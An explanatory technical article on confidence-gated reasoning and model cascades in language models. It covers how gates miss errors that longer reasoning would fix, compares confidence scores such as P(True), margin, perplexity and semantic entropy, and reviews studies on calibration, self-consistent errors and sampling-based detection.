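# Missed escalation in language models that reason longer only when unsure

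## How a confidence gate works and how it can miss an error

A large language model can answer a question immediately, or it can first write out intermediate steps, sometimes thousands of words of them. This written reasoning helps most on mathematics and other problems with many steps. It makes no difference on many everyday questions and occasionally turns a right answer into a wrong one, but it always adds time and expense. Many systems therefore answer quickly by default and reason only when something suggests that the quick answer is doubtful. Others similarly use a small, cheap model first and turn to a large, expensive one only when the first answer seems doubtful.

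The model's quick answer is the *fast path*, and its longer reasoning is the *slow path*. The *gate* is the rule that decides which questions go from the fast path to the slow path, and sending a question on is called *escalation*. A gate makes a needless escalation when it sends on a question that the fast path had already answered correctly. It makes a *missed escalation* when it accepts a wrong fast answer that the slow path would have corrected. Needless escalations show up as extra compute, but missed ones leave no trace in ordinary use, because the slow path never ran and there is no better answer to compare with the one given.

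The idea is much older than language models. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) derived the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may decline to classify an input, and showed how its refusal rate relates to its error rate. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys the field that grew from this work, in which refused cases can go to a human expert. Computer-vision researchers later built cascades, where a small classifier handles the easy images and passes the rest to a larger one. *FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) applied cascades to commercial language models. On a set of financial headlines, its system first asked GPT-J, a cheap model, and kept the answer if a small scoring model rated it above 0.96. Otherwise it asked J1-L and kept that answer if it scored above 0.37, and it sent the remaining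 headlines to GPT-4. Compared with using GPT-4 alone, this cut the cost by 80% and raised accuracy by 1.5%. By 2025 a single model could answer with either less or more reasoning. *Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) used Qwen3 and GPT-OSS, open models from Alibaba and OpenAI whose users can switch reasoning off or set its length. According to documentation from AWS, Amazon's cloud service, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and older models need a developer to set a reasoning budget, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 supports only a mode in which the model itself determines how much to reason.

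### The rule, and one thousand questions

In the simplest gate, which Lewis-Lim and colleagues study, the model answers directly and the system computes a confidence score *s*, which should be higher when the answer is more likely to be right. The operator sets a threshold τ. If *s* < τ, the system runs the question again with reasoning on and uses the new answer; otherwise it keeps the direct answer. *Language Model Cascades* (Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2024) uses the same rule to choose between a small and a large model, so the rule does not depend on whether the slower option is reasoning or a larger model. A few systems blend the two answers instead of replacing one with the other. The models in *StartLux-Decision* (2026), which reason on roughly 28% to 33% of questions at their default threshold, average the probabilities from before and after reasoning. But on one of the paper's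 tests, the middle-sized model scored 56.6% with equal weights and 61.5% when it used only the later probabilities.

Suppose such a system is given 1,000 questions and the fast path answers 800 correctly. The slow path would correct 150 of the 200 errors (the *fixable errors*), but it would also replace 20 of the 800 right answers with wrong ones. If the gate escalates 300 questions, the 1,000 divide as follows.

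| | Escalated | Kept on the fast path | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both paths right | 155 | 625 | 780 |
| Fast right, slow wrong | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Fast wrong, slow right (fixable) | 110 | 40 | 150 |
| Both paths wrong | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| All questions | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

The system gets 640 answers right on the fast path and 265 on the slow one, for an accuracy of 90.5%. Always answering fast would give 80%, and always reasoning would give 93%. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026) gives the general identity that accuracy with a gate equals the accuracy of the fast path plus the net gain on the escalated questions, here 80% + (110 − 5)/1,000. Compared with always reasoning, the gate loses 40 right answers to missed escalations but keeps 15 that the slow path would have gotten wrong, which also gives 930 − 40 + 15 = 905 right answers.

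A gate can be more accurate than the slow path alone if the slow path gets enough problems wrong that the fast path got right. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, observed this on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. A small Gemma model got 37.2% of 250 problems right and a Gemma model twelve times its size got 48.4%, but a gate that escalated 56% of the problems to the larger model reached 52.8%. Higher accuracy than the slow path therefore doesn't prove that a gate missed few errors.

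Lewis-Lim and colleagues compare each gate with two others. The first escalates the same share of questions at random, so its expected accuracy is the weighted average of the two paths. With 30% escalated, that is 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 93%, or 83.9%, so the confidence score in the example adds 6.6 points to reach 90.5%. The second is an oracle that reasons exactly when the fast answer is wrong. It would escalate 200 questions and get 95%, which is 45 more correct answers than the real gate gets. The difference is made up of the 40 missed escalations and the 5 broken answers.

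The gate missed 40 of the 150 fixable errors, or 27%, so its *capture rate* is 73%. Those 40 missed escalations make up 5.7% of the 700 *accepted answers*, the fast answers that the gate let stand, and 4% of all 1,000 questions. A reported "miss rate" could use any of these three denominators, so readers need to know which one to interpret it. The capture rate describes the gate itself and is the figure to use when comparing gates. The 5.7% is more useful to someone who has just received a fast answer, and the 4% is the number of percentage points of accuracy the system loses because of the misses.

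The figures can also change in different ways. On an easier set with only 30 fixable errors in 1,000 questions, a gate with the same capture rate would miss 8 of them. Its miss rate over all questions would drop from 4% to 0.8%, although the gate would be no better. The share of accepted answers that are misses can also rise while the number of misses falls. If the operator raises the threshold so that 200 more questions escalate, and these contain only 10 fixable errors, 30 misses remain among 500 accepted answers, or 6%. This happens only where the score ranks answers badly, but such scores are fairly common. Lewis-Lim and colleagues put these misses in a category called "Missed Fix" and report it as a share of all questions, which always gives the smallest figure.

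Only 40 of the 60 wrong accepted answers in the example are missed escalations, because the slow path would have got the other 20 wrong too. To separate the 40 from the 20, an evaluator has to run the slow path on the accepted questions as well and know the right answers. Pishehvar and colleagues note that their measures of harmful and wasted escalation likewise can't be computed while a system is in use. Even in a test, chance can change which row of the table a question falls in. When they drew fresh samples from the same small model on the same 250 problems, its accuracy moved from 37.2% to 39.2%.

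Raising the threshold reduces missed errors but takes more time and compute. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports this tradeoff for a system in which a fast judge, JEV, picks the better of two answers and passes doubtful pairs to GPT-6. At a threshold of 0.5, the system escalates nothing, and its accuracy on one set of pairs is 10 points below GPT-6's. At 0.7, it escalates 28% of pairs and the gap is 4.5 points. At 0.9, it escalates 58% and the gap is 0.25 points, which is within the margin of error. Over this range, the average time per pair rises from 0.18 to 1.49 seconds, compared with 2.37 seconds when every pair is escalated. The right threshold depends on the budget and on how much harm an error would do.

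### Three kinds of gate

All of these gates score an answer that already exists. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) calls this cascading and distinguishes it from routing, in which a *router* reads only the question and picks a path before any model has answered. One of the routers it surveys, RouteLLM, learned from people's votes between pairs of answers to predict whether a strong model would beat a weak one on a given question. Another, the vLLM Semantic Router, classifies the intent and complexity of a request and turns reasoning on or off accordingly. A router avoids generating a fast answer that the system would then discard. But it has less information than a gate that sees the answer, and the wording of a question that looks easy may give no sign that the small model will get it wrong. Some systems use a router first and then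 score any answer the small model produces.

How much a router loses by seeing only the question depends on how well the text reveals the question's difficulty. Pishehvar and colleagues tested this by comparing measures of difficulty with a score built from ten of the small model's sampled answers. On made-up arithmetic problems, they ranked questions by the number of digits and operations, which a few lines of code can count, and this identified the small model's errors about as well as the score did. On the GSM8K word problems, they used the number of calculation steps in the official solution, which no real router would have, and the score was still far better. The small model's answers to the word problems therefore carried information that even a good measure of difficulty lacked.

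Other models decide for themselves whether to reason. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes AdaptThink, a method that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward) to make a model skip its reasoning as often as it can without losing accuracy. *Steering thinking*, Anthropic's guide for developers, says that its Claude models may also answer without reasoning, depending on the complexity of the input. A developer can shift this decision with an effort setting, from "low", where the model skips reasoning on simple tasks, to "max", where it always reasons. Instructions in the prompt also shift it, and their effect can depend on the exact wording. But the developer gets no score and sets no numerical threshold, so finding out what the model misses means running the same questions under different settings and comparing the answers. Anthropic recommends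 doing this before deploying a prompt that discourages reasoning, and warns that such a prompt may lower quality.

Hendrickx and colleagues found the same three designs in the older literature on rejection, and the weaknesses they describe apply well here too. A separate rejector, which filters inputs before the predictor runs, cannot learn from the predictor's mistakes. A rejector that depends on the predictor's output is only as good as the confidence measure it uses. An integrated rejector, trained with the predictor as a single model, can suit the task better than either, but prediction and rejection affect each other during training, and an observer cannot tell their effects apart.

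With any gate, the fast and reasoning paths may be less distinct than their names suggest. In Qwen3 and similar models, a marker in the prompt is meant to turn reasoning off, but *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) shows that it does so only in part. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 wrote an average of 4,062 tokens (words or pieces of words) with reasoning off and 11,394 with it on. Its accuracy was 24% with reasoning off and 63% with it on. On such problems, a gate in front of this model would be choosing between a "fast" path that still produces long answers and a reasoning path that is 39 percentage points more accurate.

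### Where the score comes from

Five confidence scores are in common use. The most direct is the probability that the model assigned to its own answer. On a multiple-choice question this is the probability of the chosen letter. For longer answers the usual summary is perplexity,

PPL = exp( −(1/T) · Σ log p_t ),

where T is the number of tokens in the answer and p_t the probability that the model gave to token t. Perplexity is 1 when the model was certain of every token and grows with doubt, so the gate escalates above the threshold instead of below it. The average over tokens has a cost. An answer of ten tokens, nine of them at 99% and one at 30%, has a perplexity of 1.14, and so does an answer whose ten tokens each had 88%. If the token at 30% is the name or the date that the question asked for, the average has buried the only doubt that mattered. Gupta and colleagues found this pattern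 in translations, and they found that summing is no cure, because a sum penalises long answers whatever their quality while an average tends to penalise short ones. Looking at the least certain tokens often did better, but no single cut-off worked on every task, and they ended up training a small model to combine several.

The *margin* is the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely options. If the model gives its answer 55% and the runner-up 40%, the margin is 0.15. If the answer stays at 55% but the runner-up is at 5%, the margin is 0.50. To compute *P(True)*, the system shows the model its own answer in a second pass, asks whether it is (A) true or (B) false, and takes the probability of "A". *Stated confidence* is a number between 0 and 1 that the model writes after its answer. This method is simpler and needs no access to the probabilities, which many commercial services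 do not expose. However, Moslem and Kelleher report a comparison of eight methods for small models in which the stated numbers bore little relation to whether the answers were right, and perplexity did better.

The last score is *agreement between repeated samples*. Pishehvar and colleagues ask the small model the same question ten times with some randomness in its choice of words, extract the final answers, group those that mean the same, and compute the entropy of the groups, H = −Σ p log p, where p is the share of samples in each group. They divide by log 10 to scale the result from 0 to 1. Ten identical answers give 0, a split of seven to three gives 0.27, and ten different answers give 1. The gate escalates when the entropy is high, so it misses a wrong answer that turns up in all ten samples, which gets the same 0 as a right one. The system must also generate ten answers before deciding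 whether to escalate. They assume that an answer from the large Gemma model takes twelve times the resources of one from the small model. On that assumption, the gate that escalated 56% of problems uses the equivalent of 16.7 small-model answers per question, while calling the large model every time uses 12. With five samples the ranking was about as good, and at some thresholds the gate used fewer resources than the large model alone at equal or better accuracy.

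### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score can be good in two senses, and they are not equally important for a gate. *Calibration* means that confidence matches accuracy, so 80% of the answers given at 80% confidence should be right. It is usually measured by *expected calibration error* (ECE). Answers are grouped into bins by confidence, and ECE is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by bin size. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 fast answers have a confidence of 95% and 450 of them are right, while the other 500 have a confidence of 75% and 350 are right. Accuracy is 90% in the first bin and 70% in the second, so both gaps are 5 points and the ECE is 0.05.

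*Discrimination* is how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures this. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A ranking no better than chance has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1.

Now suppose all 1,000 fast answers have a confidence of exactly 80%. Since 800 of them are right, calibration is perfect and the ECE is zero, but a gate can't use the score to decide which questions to escalate. A threshold of 80% or lower escalates nothing, so the system misses all 150 fixable errors, and any higher threshold escalates everything. No threshold selects just 300 questions. The AUROC is 0.5 because every comparison is a tie. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, gives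 the same illustration with 30%, and also cites earlier work in which language models' stated confidence collapsed to nearly constant values in low-resource languages, so the case is less artificial than it may look.

A badly calibrated score can also separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly. If all the right answers scored 0.99 and all the wrong ones 0.98, the ECE would be terrible, at about 0.2, but a threshold of 0.985 would separate them without a mistake. Correcting a score's calibration therefore does not by itself reduce missed escalations. If the correction keeps the scores in the same order, the gate can only divide the answers in the same ways as before, at different thresholds. Grimbly measured this in 16 African languages. On questions from a translated knowledge test, the AUROC of answer probability was 0.60, against 0.82 in English, and a model held to its English error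 rate could answer only 7.6% of the African-language questions. Recalibration lowered the calibration error but did not change that share. Calibration does let an operator who wants to escalate every answer with less than an 80% chance of being right set the threshold at 0.8.

AUROC is also a limited guide to misses, because it summarises performance across all thresholds and a gate uses only one. The gate in the example escalates 140 of the 200 wrong fast answers and 160 of the 800 right ones. These fractions are compatible with any AUROC between 0.56 and 0.94, depending on how the score orders the answers on either side of the threshold. The capture rate at the threshold in use is more informative.

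Most evaluations of a confidence score test whether it separates right fast answers from wrong ones. Missed escalation concerns only the wrong answers that the slow path would correct, and these are harder to detect. Using the same scores on the same 250 problems, Pishehvar and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.871 for the small model's errors and 0.734 for its fixable errors. In a second sample of 150 problems, the figures were 0.863 and 0.648. They attribute the gap to fixable errors falling in the middle of the range of difficulty. Both models get the easy questions right and fail on the hardest, so a score that rises with difficulty gives priority to questions that neither model can answer. The ideal rule escalates when the expected gain outweighs the extra computation. In *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) proved that confidence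 in the fast answer is enough if it ranks questions in the same order as the gain from escalating them, and that it can fail badly when, for instance, the second model does well only on certain questions.

*ThinkJev* (2026) reports an extreme case in which a gate escalates 97.8% of a set of chess puzzles, although reasoning raises accuracy on them only from 40.4% to 45.8%. Under a fixed budget, escalations that don't help take places from ones that would. The gate in the example uses 30 of its 300 escalations on errors that the slow path cannot correct. If those 30 scored above the threshold, among the right answers, that would free 30 places for the 40 fixable errors still on the fast path.

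## Confidence-gated reasoning tested on seven question sets

Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested the simple gate on three open models, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B, whose names give their sizes in billions of parameters. They used 10,043 questions from seven public test sets. Two of the sets concern everyday matters. CommonsenseQA (1,221 questions) includes questions such as where you would put a glass after drinking from it, and StrategyQA (2,290) includes questions such as whether a Nike shoebox would be too small to fit a swan in. The other five contain math word problems (GSM8K, 1,319), exam questions on many subjects (MMLU-Redux, 3,000), graduate-level science questions (GPQA, 448), questions from the American law school admission test (1,009), and questions that take several steps of reasoning about a short story (MuSR, 756).

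Overall, reasoning raised accuracy from 57.8% to 79.1% on Qwen3-8B, from 67.8% to 83.8% on Qwen3-32B and from 54.1% to 79.9% on GPT-OSS-20B. The researchers tested four confidence scores (P(True), stated confidence, margin and perplexity) against random escalation and an oracle. To set each threshold, they searched a random tenth of the data for a setting that reduced reasoning while keeping accuracy within one percentage point of always reasoning. They repeated this with 100 different tenths and averaged the results.

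### What the gates missed

The next table shows how the questions divided under each model's best score, which was P(True) for both Qwen models and the margin for GPT-OSS-20B. The names in quotation marks come from the study, and "CoT" stands for chain of thought, or written reasoning.

| Share of all questions | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated, and reasoning corrected the error ("CoT Fixed") | 24.7% | 18.8% | 29.9% |
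| Kept, and the fast answer was right ("Direct") | 7.0% | 23.5% | 27.2% |
| Escalated, though the fast answer was right ("Excess CoT") | 50.8% | 44.4% | 26.5% |
| Kept, though reasoning would have corrected it ("Missed Fix") | 1.2% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Wrong on both paths ("Both Fail") | 16.2% | 12.1% | 15.0% |

Missed escalations are the smallest group on every model. The first and fourth rows give the capture rate, which is the share of fixable errors that the gate escalated. On Qwen3-8B, reasoning could correct errors on 25.9% of all questions, and the gate escalated most of these (24.7% of all questions), for a capture rate of 95%. The rate was 94% on Qwen3-32B and 96% on GPT-OSS-20B.

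These high rates partly reflect how often the gates escalated. Qwen3-8B reasoned on 90.8% of the questions, Qwen3-32B on 73.8% and GPT-OSS-20B on 68.1%. A gate that escalated questions at random would, on average, capture the same share of fixable errors as the share of questions it escalated. Compared with that baseline, the confidence score added less than five percentage points on Qwen3-8B, whose gate missed few fixable errors mainly because it escalated so often. The score contributed more on the other two models, adding about 20 points on Qwen3-32B and 28 on GPT-OSS-20B.

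The price was needless escalation. The study's figures give the following rates, of which the last three rows are calculated here from its averages.

| | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions escalated | 90.8% | 73.8% | 68.1% |
| Accuracy with the gate | 78.4% | 82.8% | 79.1% |
| Capture rate | 95% | 94% | 96% |
| Right fast answers escalated needlessly | 88% | 65% | 49% |
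| Accepted answers that are missed escalations | 13% | 5% | 4% |

Qwen3-8B looks worse in the last row. Its misses make up 1.2% of all questions, slightly less than for the other two models, but its gate accepted only 9.2% of the fast answers. About one in eight of these accepted answers was an error that reasoning would have corrected, and another one in nine was wrong on both paths. The fast answers that the gate accepted as safe were therefore right about 76% of the time.

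The share of tokens saved was also smaller than the share of questions on which the models skipped reasoning. GPT-OSS-20B skipped reasoning on 32% of the questions but saved 13% of the tokens that reasoning would have used. Qwen3-32B skipped 26% and saved 19%, and Qwen3-8B skipped 9% and saved 7%. The models evidently would not have reasoned for long on the questions where they skipped reasoning.

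### Scores that work on one model and fail on another

On both Qwen models, the tuned gate escalated every question when it used the margin or perplexity, so it missed no necessary escalations but saved no reasoning. Lewis-Lim and colleagues found a likely cause when they gave the gate a budget, such as reasoning on 40% of questions, and had it keep adjusting its threshold to the scores it had already seen. Results for these two scores were unstable at medium and high budgets, which they attributed to the scores no longer being well separated. When scores are close together, the tuning procedure has trouble finding a cut-off that accepts a group of answers nearly as accurate as the reasoned ones, so the safe choice is to escalate every question.

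Stated confidence did almost as badly on all three models, even though the prompt told the model to consider the difficulty of the task and its own knowledge. The tuned gates escalated between 98.9% and 100% of the questions and saved fewer than four tokens per question.

P(True) was the only useful score on the Qwen models, but on GPT-OSS-20B it led the gate to reason on 95.5% of questions. With the margin and perplexity, which had failed on the Qwen models, the gate reasoned on 68.1% and 70.6%. A developer who chose the best score for one model and kept it for another could therefore lose nearly all the benefit. Because the tuning in this setup holds accuracy steady, a poor score would lead to unnecessary reasoning, whereas under a fixed budget it would lead to missed escalations. On Qwen3-8B, no score consistently beat random escalation across the range of budgets. A random gate that could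 reason on only half the questions would miss half the fixable errors, or about 13% of all questions, roughly ten times the 1.2% in the outcome table.

The authors suggest that larger models can judge their own answers more reliably. Qwen3-32B does give better results than Qwen3-8B, but these are only two sizes in one family. GPT-OSS-20B, from another developer, is nominally smaller than Qwen3-32B, yet its best gate skipped longer reasoning on more questions.

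### Everyday questions, arithmetic and graduate science

How much each kind of error matters depends on the question set. On GSM8K, direct answers often fail and reasoning is highly accurate, so reasoning can correct most wrong direct answers. In one problem, 24 people are invited to a party, 8 are ill, and a quarter of that number have other plans. The model's direct answer was 25, more than the number invited, but it got the correct answer of 14 after writing out the steps. A gate that escalates nearly everything is close to ideal on such a set, and any direct answer it accepts has a substantial risk of being a missed escalation.

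The commonsense examples went differently. The model answered the question about the swan and the shoebox correctly with a P(True) of 0.99, so the gate accepted the answer and saved 284 tokens. It also answered correctly that the glass goes in the dishwasher, but with a P(True) of only 0.59, so the gate triggered reasoning, which produced the same answer. A cabinet was also among the options and is a plausible place for a glass, so the doubt may come from the question itself, and reasoning can't do much about that kind of doubt.

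GPQA is hard in another way, because models can get its graduate-level science questions wrong even when they reason. When they reasoned, the models wrote several times as many tokens on GPQA as on GSM8K. A low score on GPQA is therefore weaker evidence that reasoning will help. *ThinkJev* attributes the small savings of its own gate to the difference between wrong answers and those that reasoning can fix.

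With GPT-OSS-20B, the gate escalated 96% of the fixable errors but, by subtraction, only about 78% of the errors that reasoning could not correct. This is surprising because Pishehvar and colleagues had found that fixable errors were harder to detect. Mixing such different question sets may explain the result. Perhaps many of the fixable errors were failed calculations about which the model was visibly unsure, while more of the others were confident mistakes about facts or stories. The published outcome table combines all seven sets, so it can't confirm this explanation or show which sets the missed escalations came from.

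### Right answers that reasoning overturned

The outcome table has no row for right fast answers that became wrong after reasoning. They are included under "Excess CoT", and their number can be estimated by comparing the table with the reported accuracy. This only works if both sets of figures come from the same thresholds. According to the study they do, and the reported escalation rates are consistent with that. On Qwen3-8B, the two groups of escalated questions with at least one right answer add up to 75.5%. Both paths failed on another 16.2%, so the escalation rate should be between 75.5% and 91.7%, depending on how many of those were escalated. The reported rate is 90.8%. The rates for the other two models also fall within the ranges calculated this way.

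If reasoning had never turned a right answer into a wrong one, the Qwen3-8B gate would have scored 7.0 + 24.7 + 50.8 = 82.5%, but it scored 78.4%. The difference, 4.1% of questions, should be those that the fast path got right and the slow path got wrong. The same calculation gives 3.9% for Qwen3-32B and 4.5% for GPT-OSS-20B. Lewis-Lim and colleagues do not report these figures, and they are inferred from rounded averages, but they suggest that the gates lost about three times as many right answers to reasoning as to missed escalations.

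Reasoning on every question would have turned a correct fast answer into a wrong one on between 4% and 5% of all questions, and the gates prevented only about a tenth of these losses. GPT-OSS-20B's gate accepted half of all the correct fast answers but very few of those that reasoning would have made wrong. Accepting more answers would not necessarily have saved them, because most had low confidence scores, and a threshold low enough to keep them would also accept many errors that reasoning could fix.

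Some of the changes were probably due to chance, since the models sampled their words with some randomness. But other work suggests that reasoning itself causes some of the errors. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) found that when Qwen3 models of several sizes reasoned about trivia questions, they overturned some of their correct answers and corrected some wrong ones. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) looked at 80 cases in which R1-32B, a DeepSeek reasoning model, went from right to wrong on competition mathematics when allowed to think longer. In 54 of them (67.5%), the model had explicitly abandoned a correct answer. On one counting problem, it reached the correct answer of 220 within 4,000 tokens, then concluded that it had overcounted and changed the answer to 198. These cases compare longer reasoning with shorter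 reasoning, so the proportion may not apply to a gate whose fast path doesn't reason at all.

The problem persists in newer models. On *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests operations on individual characters such as recognizing palindromes, Qwen3.6-27B scored 0.899 without reasoning and 0.819 with it when the prompt included one worked example. Gemma4-31B did about equally well either way. How often reasoning helps compared with how often it hurts depends heavily on the task. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), models compared the quality of answers. On the items that involved reasoning, only the reasoning mode was right in 16.58% of cases, and only the direct mode was right in 1.72%. Reasoning thus produced nearly ten gains for each loss, compared with five or six when models always reasoned in the Lewis-Lim experiments.

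### What a one-point tolerance permits

The three models have almost the same rate of missed escalations, 1.2% or 1.3%, though their gates differ greatly in quality. This is largely because the tuning procedure lets each gate accept answers until the net loss from skipping reasoning approaches one point. On Qwen3-8B, the gate lost 1.2 points to misses and regained about 0.5 by keeping right answers that reasoning would have overturned, a net loss of 0.7 points. With a better confidence score, a gate can accept more answers before reaching that limit, which reduces needless escalation but hardly reduces misses.

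A gate can also miss fixable errors on more than 1% of questions and still stay within the one-point tolerance. On Qwen3-8B, always reasoning turned correct answers into wrong ones on about 4.7% of questions. A gate that protected all of those answers could miss fixable errors on 5.7% of questions, more than a fifth of all fixable errors, and still be within one point of always reasoning. None of the tested gates came near this, because they protected so few correct answers, but an operator who checks only average accuracy would not notice if one did.

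An average can also hide where the errors fall. GPQA makes up less than 5% of the questions, so if a one-point loss over the whole collection fell entirely on GPQA, accuracy there would drop by about 22 points. The same could happen to a rare but important type of request in a working system. Average accuracy also counts a wrong dosage the same as a wrong trivia answer. The limit applied to the tenth of the data used for tuning, with no statistical guarantee for new questions. The chosen threshold also depended on which tenth was drawn, and the escalation rate of the best gates had a standard deviation of 4 to 6 points across draws.

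It is uncertain how far the numbers apply to current systems. All three models date from 2025 and are small compared with the leading models of late 2026. A stronger fast path would leave fewer errors to catch, but it might give the remaining wrong answers with more confidence. The tests also had short answers that a program can mark, such as a letter, a yes or no, or a number. P(True) and the margin are easy to interpret for such answers, but much harder to interpret for a page of advice with one wrong sentence. Saving much reasoning still seems to be difficult with newer models, since *ThinkJev* found the same problem in October 2026 with Qwen3.5-27B among its models.

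## Wrong answers that a model gives every time

The gates in the Lewis-Lim experiments computed their scores from a single answer. A gate can also run the same question through the model several times and escalate when the answers differ. This method doesn't need access to the model's probabilities. It catches guesses well because they tend to vary from run to run, but it cannot catch a wrong answer that the model gives every time.

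### Sampling, grouping and computing entropy

The best-known method of this kind is semantic entropy. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) first have the model answer a question ten times, with some randomness in its choice of words. A language model then groups the answers by meaning, putting two together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. Finally, the system computes the entropy of the groups. In the simplest version, this is the same score that Pishehvar and colleagues used on math problems.

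One of the paper's examples is a question about the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug. The right answer is the mutant protein KRAS G12C, but a model sometimes answered KRAS G12D, a different mutant. If the model answers G12C in six of ten samples and G12D in the other four, the entropy is −(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.4 log 0.4) = 0.67, or 0.29 after dividing by log 10. A gate with a threshold of 0.2 would escalate the question.

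In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) collected repeated samples from many separate runs on multiple-choice questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science set. On one question whose right answer is B, every run was unanimous for C. Ten samples of C form a single group, so the entropy is zero and the gate keeps the wrong answer. The entropy is also zero for Farquhar and colleagues' question about which European country has fado as its national music, because every sample gives the right answer, Portugal. No entropy threshold can therefore escalate the wrong answer without also escalating the right one.

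Drawing more samples helps catch wrong answers that the model gives almost every time, but not those it gives every time. If each sample has a 95% chance of giving the same wrong answer, ten samples will all give it 60% of the time, and fifty samples will all give it 8% of the time. If the chance is 99%, fifty samples will still all give it 61% of the time. Extra samples also make it more likely that a stray wrong answer will appear when the model's usual answer is right, which leads to more needless escalation.

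Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 for detecting wrong answers across 30 combinations of model and question set, compared with 0.70 for P(True). Farquhar and colleagues claim only that it detects *confabulations*, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, and say explicitly that it does not help when a model has learned a common misconception or reasons badly in a systematic way. The grouping step can also create false doubt, as when it separated "1998" from "1 October 1998" on a question about the launch of a television service. For longer texts, the researchers split a passage into separate claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and sampled new answers to those questions. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a medical review, calls the method "readily usable as a safety gate in clinical workflows", but the method would not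 flag a wrong dose that the model repeats ten times.

### Errors that survive fifteen samples

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied these repeated errors separately from other errors. For each question, they took the model's greedy answer, which uses the most likely token at every step, and sampled 15 more with some randomness. If the greedy answer was wrong and all 16 meant the same thing, they called it a *self-consistent error*. They called every other wrong greedy answer an *inconsistent error*, even if only one sample differed.

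They counted both kinds of error in nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, on trivia questions (TriviaQA) and science questions (SciQ). Inconsistent errors fell sharply as the models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. The paper gives these results only as charts, so the numbers in this example are hypothetical. Suppose a small model makes 300 inconsistent and 100 self-consistent errors, and a larger one makes 100 of each. A gate that catches all the inconsistent errors and no others would catch 75% of the small model's errors but only 50% of the larger one's.

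The researchers then tested four families of detector on four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. The first three used the average token probability, P(True) and semantic entropy, respectively. The fourth was a *probe*, a small neural network that uses the model's internal activations and learns from labelled examples to tell right answers from wrong ones. The table gives the AUROC for each kind of error, averaged over the four models and two question sets. It also includes results for the probe combined with a second probe that uses another model's activations.

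| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe, trained on the other question set | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| The same, with a second model | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Probe, trained on the same question set | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| The same, with a second model | 0.94 | 0.86 |

Semantic entropy goes from one of the best detectors to slightly worse than chance. This partly follows from the definition, since the researchers selected errors on which the samples agreed and then tested a detector that measures agreement. Its score falls below 0.5 because these errors have almost no entropy, while the samples for some right answers vary a little. The other rows are more informative because the definition doesn't require token probability or P(True) to fail too. Even P(True), the best score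 for the Qwen models in the Lewis-Lim experiments, does only moderately well on these errors.

The probes did best, but they need access to the model's internals and a set of answers already marked right or wrong. Tan and colleagues also never ran a slow path, so their results don't show how many of the self-consistent errors it could have fixed.

### Why disagreement still predicts errors

*When Models Hesitate* (Arana, Carandang and colleagues, 2026), an ACL student workshop paper, reached a more favourable conclusion about sampling. It tested four OpenAI and Anthropic models on 130 prompts each: 50 math word problems, 50 multiple-choice questions and 30 instructions with a rule to follow, such as listing three colors as a JSON array. Each model answered each prompt five times, and the majority answer was scored. All five answers matched in 421 of the 520 cases, and 40 of these (9.5%) were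 wrong. Of the other 99, 61 (62%) were wrong.

They also ran a gate that had the model try again, with an instruction to reason step by step, whenever any of its five answers differed. Accuracy rose from 80.6% to 92.3%, compared with 100% when the model retried every prompt. The gap is 40 of the 520 prompts, which matches the number of errors on which all five samples agreed. The gate therefore missed 40 of the 101 fixable errors, a capture rate of 60%. It escalated only 19% of the prompts but used 78% as many tokens as retrying all of them, largely because it first had to generate five answers to every prompt.

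The 100% figure is surprisingly high. The four models got only 60% to 82% of the multiple-choice questions right at first, and reasoning usually turns a few right answers into wrong ones. Arana and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison mixes the general benefit of step-by-step prompting with that of choosing the right prompts. The 40 are therefore best read as an upper limit on the number of missed escalations.

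These results fit with those of Tan and colleagues because the two papers measure different groups of errors. The AUROC for all errors is a weighted average of the AUROCs for each kind of error. In the workshop paper, about 60% of the errors were unstable and 40% were stable. Weighting Tan and colleagues' averages for semantic entropy by these shares gives 0.6 × 0.88 + 0.4 × 0.46 = 0.71. Arana and colleagues measured between 0.64 and 0.80, depending on the model. Disagreement can thus be a good sign of error overall even when agreement is weak evidence that a particular answer is right.

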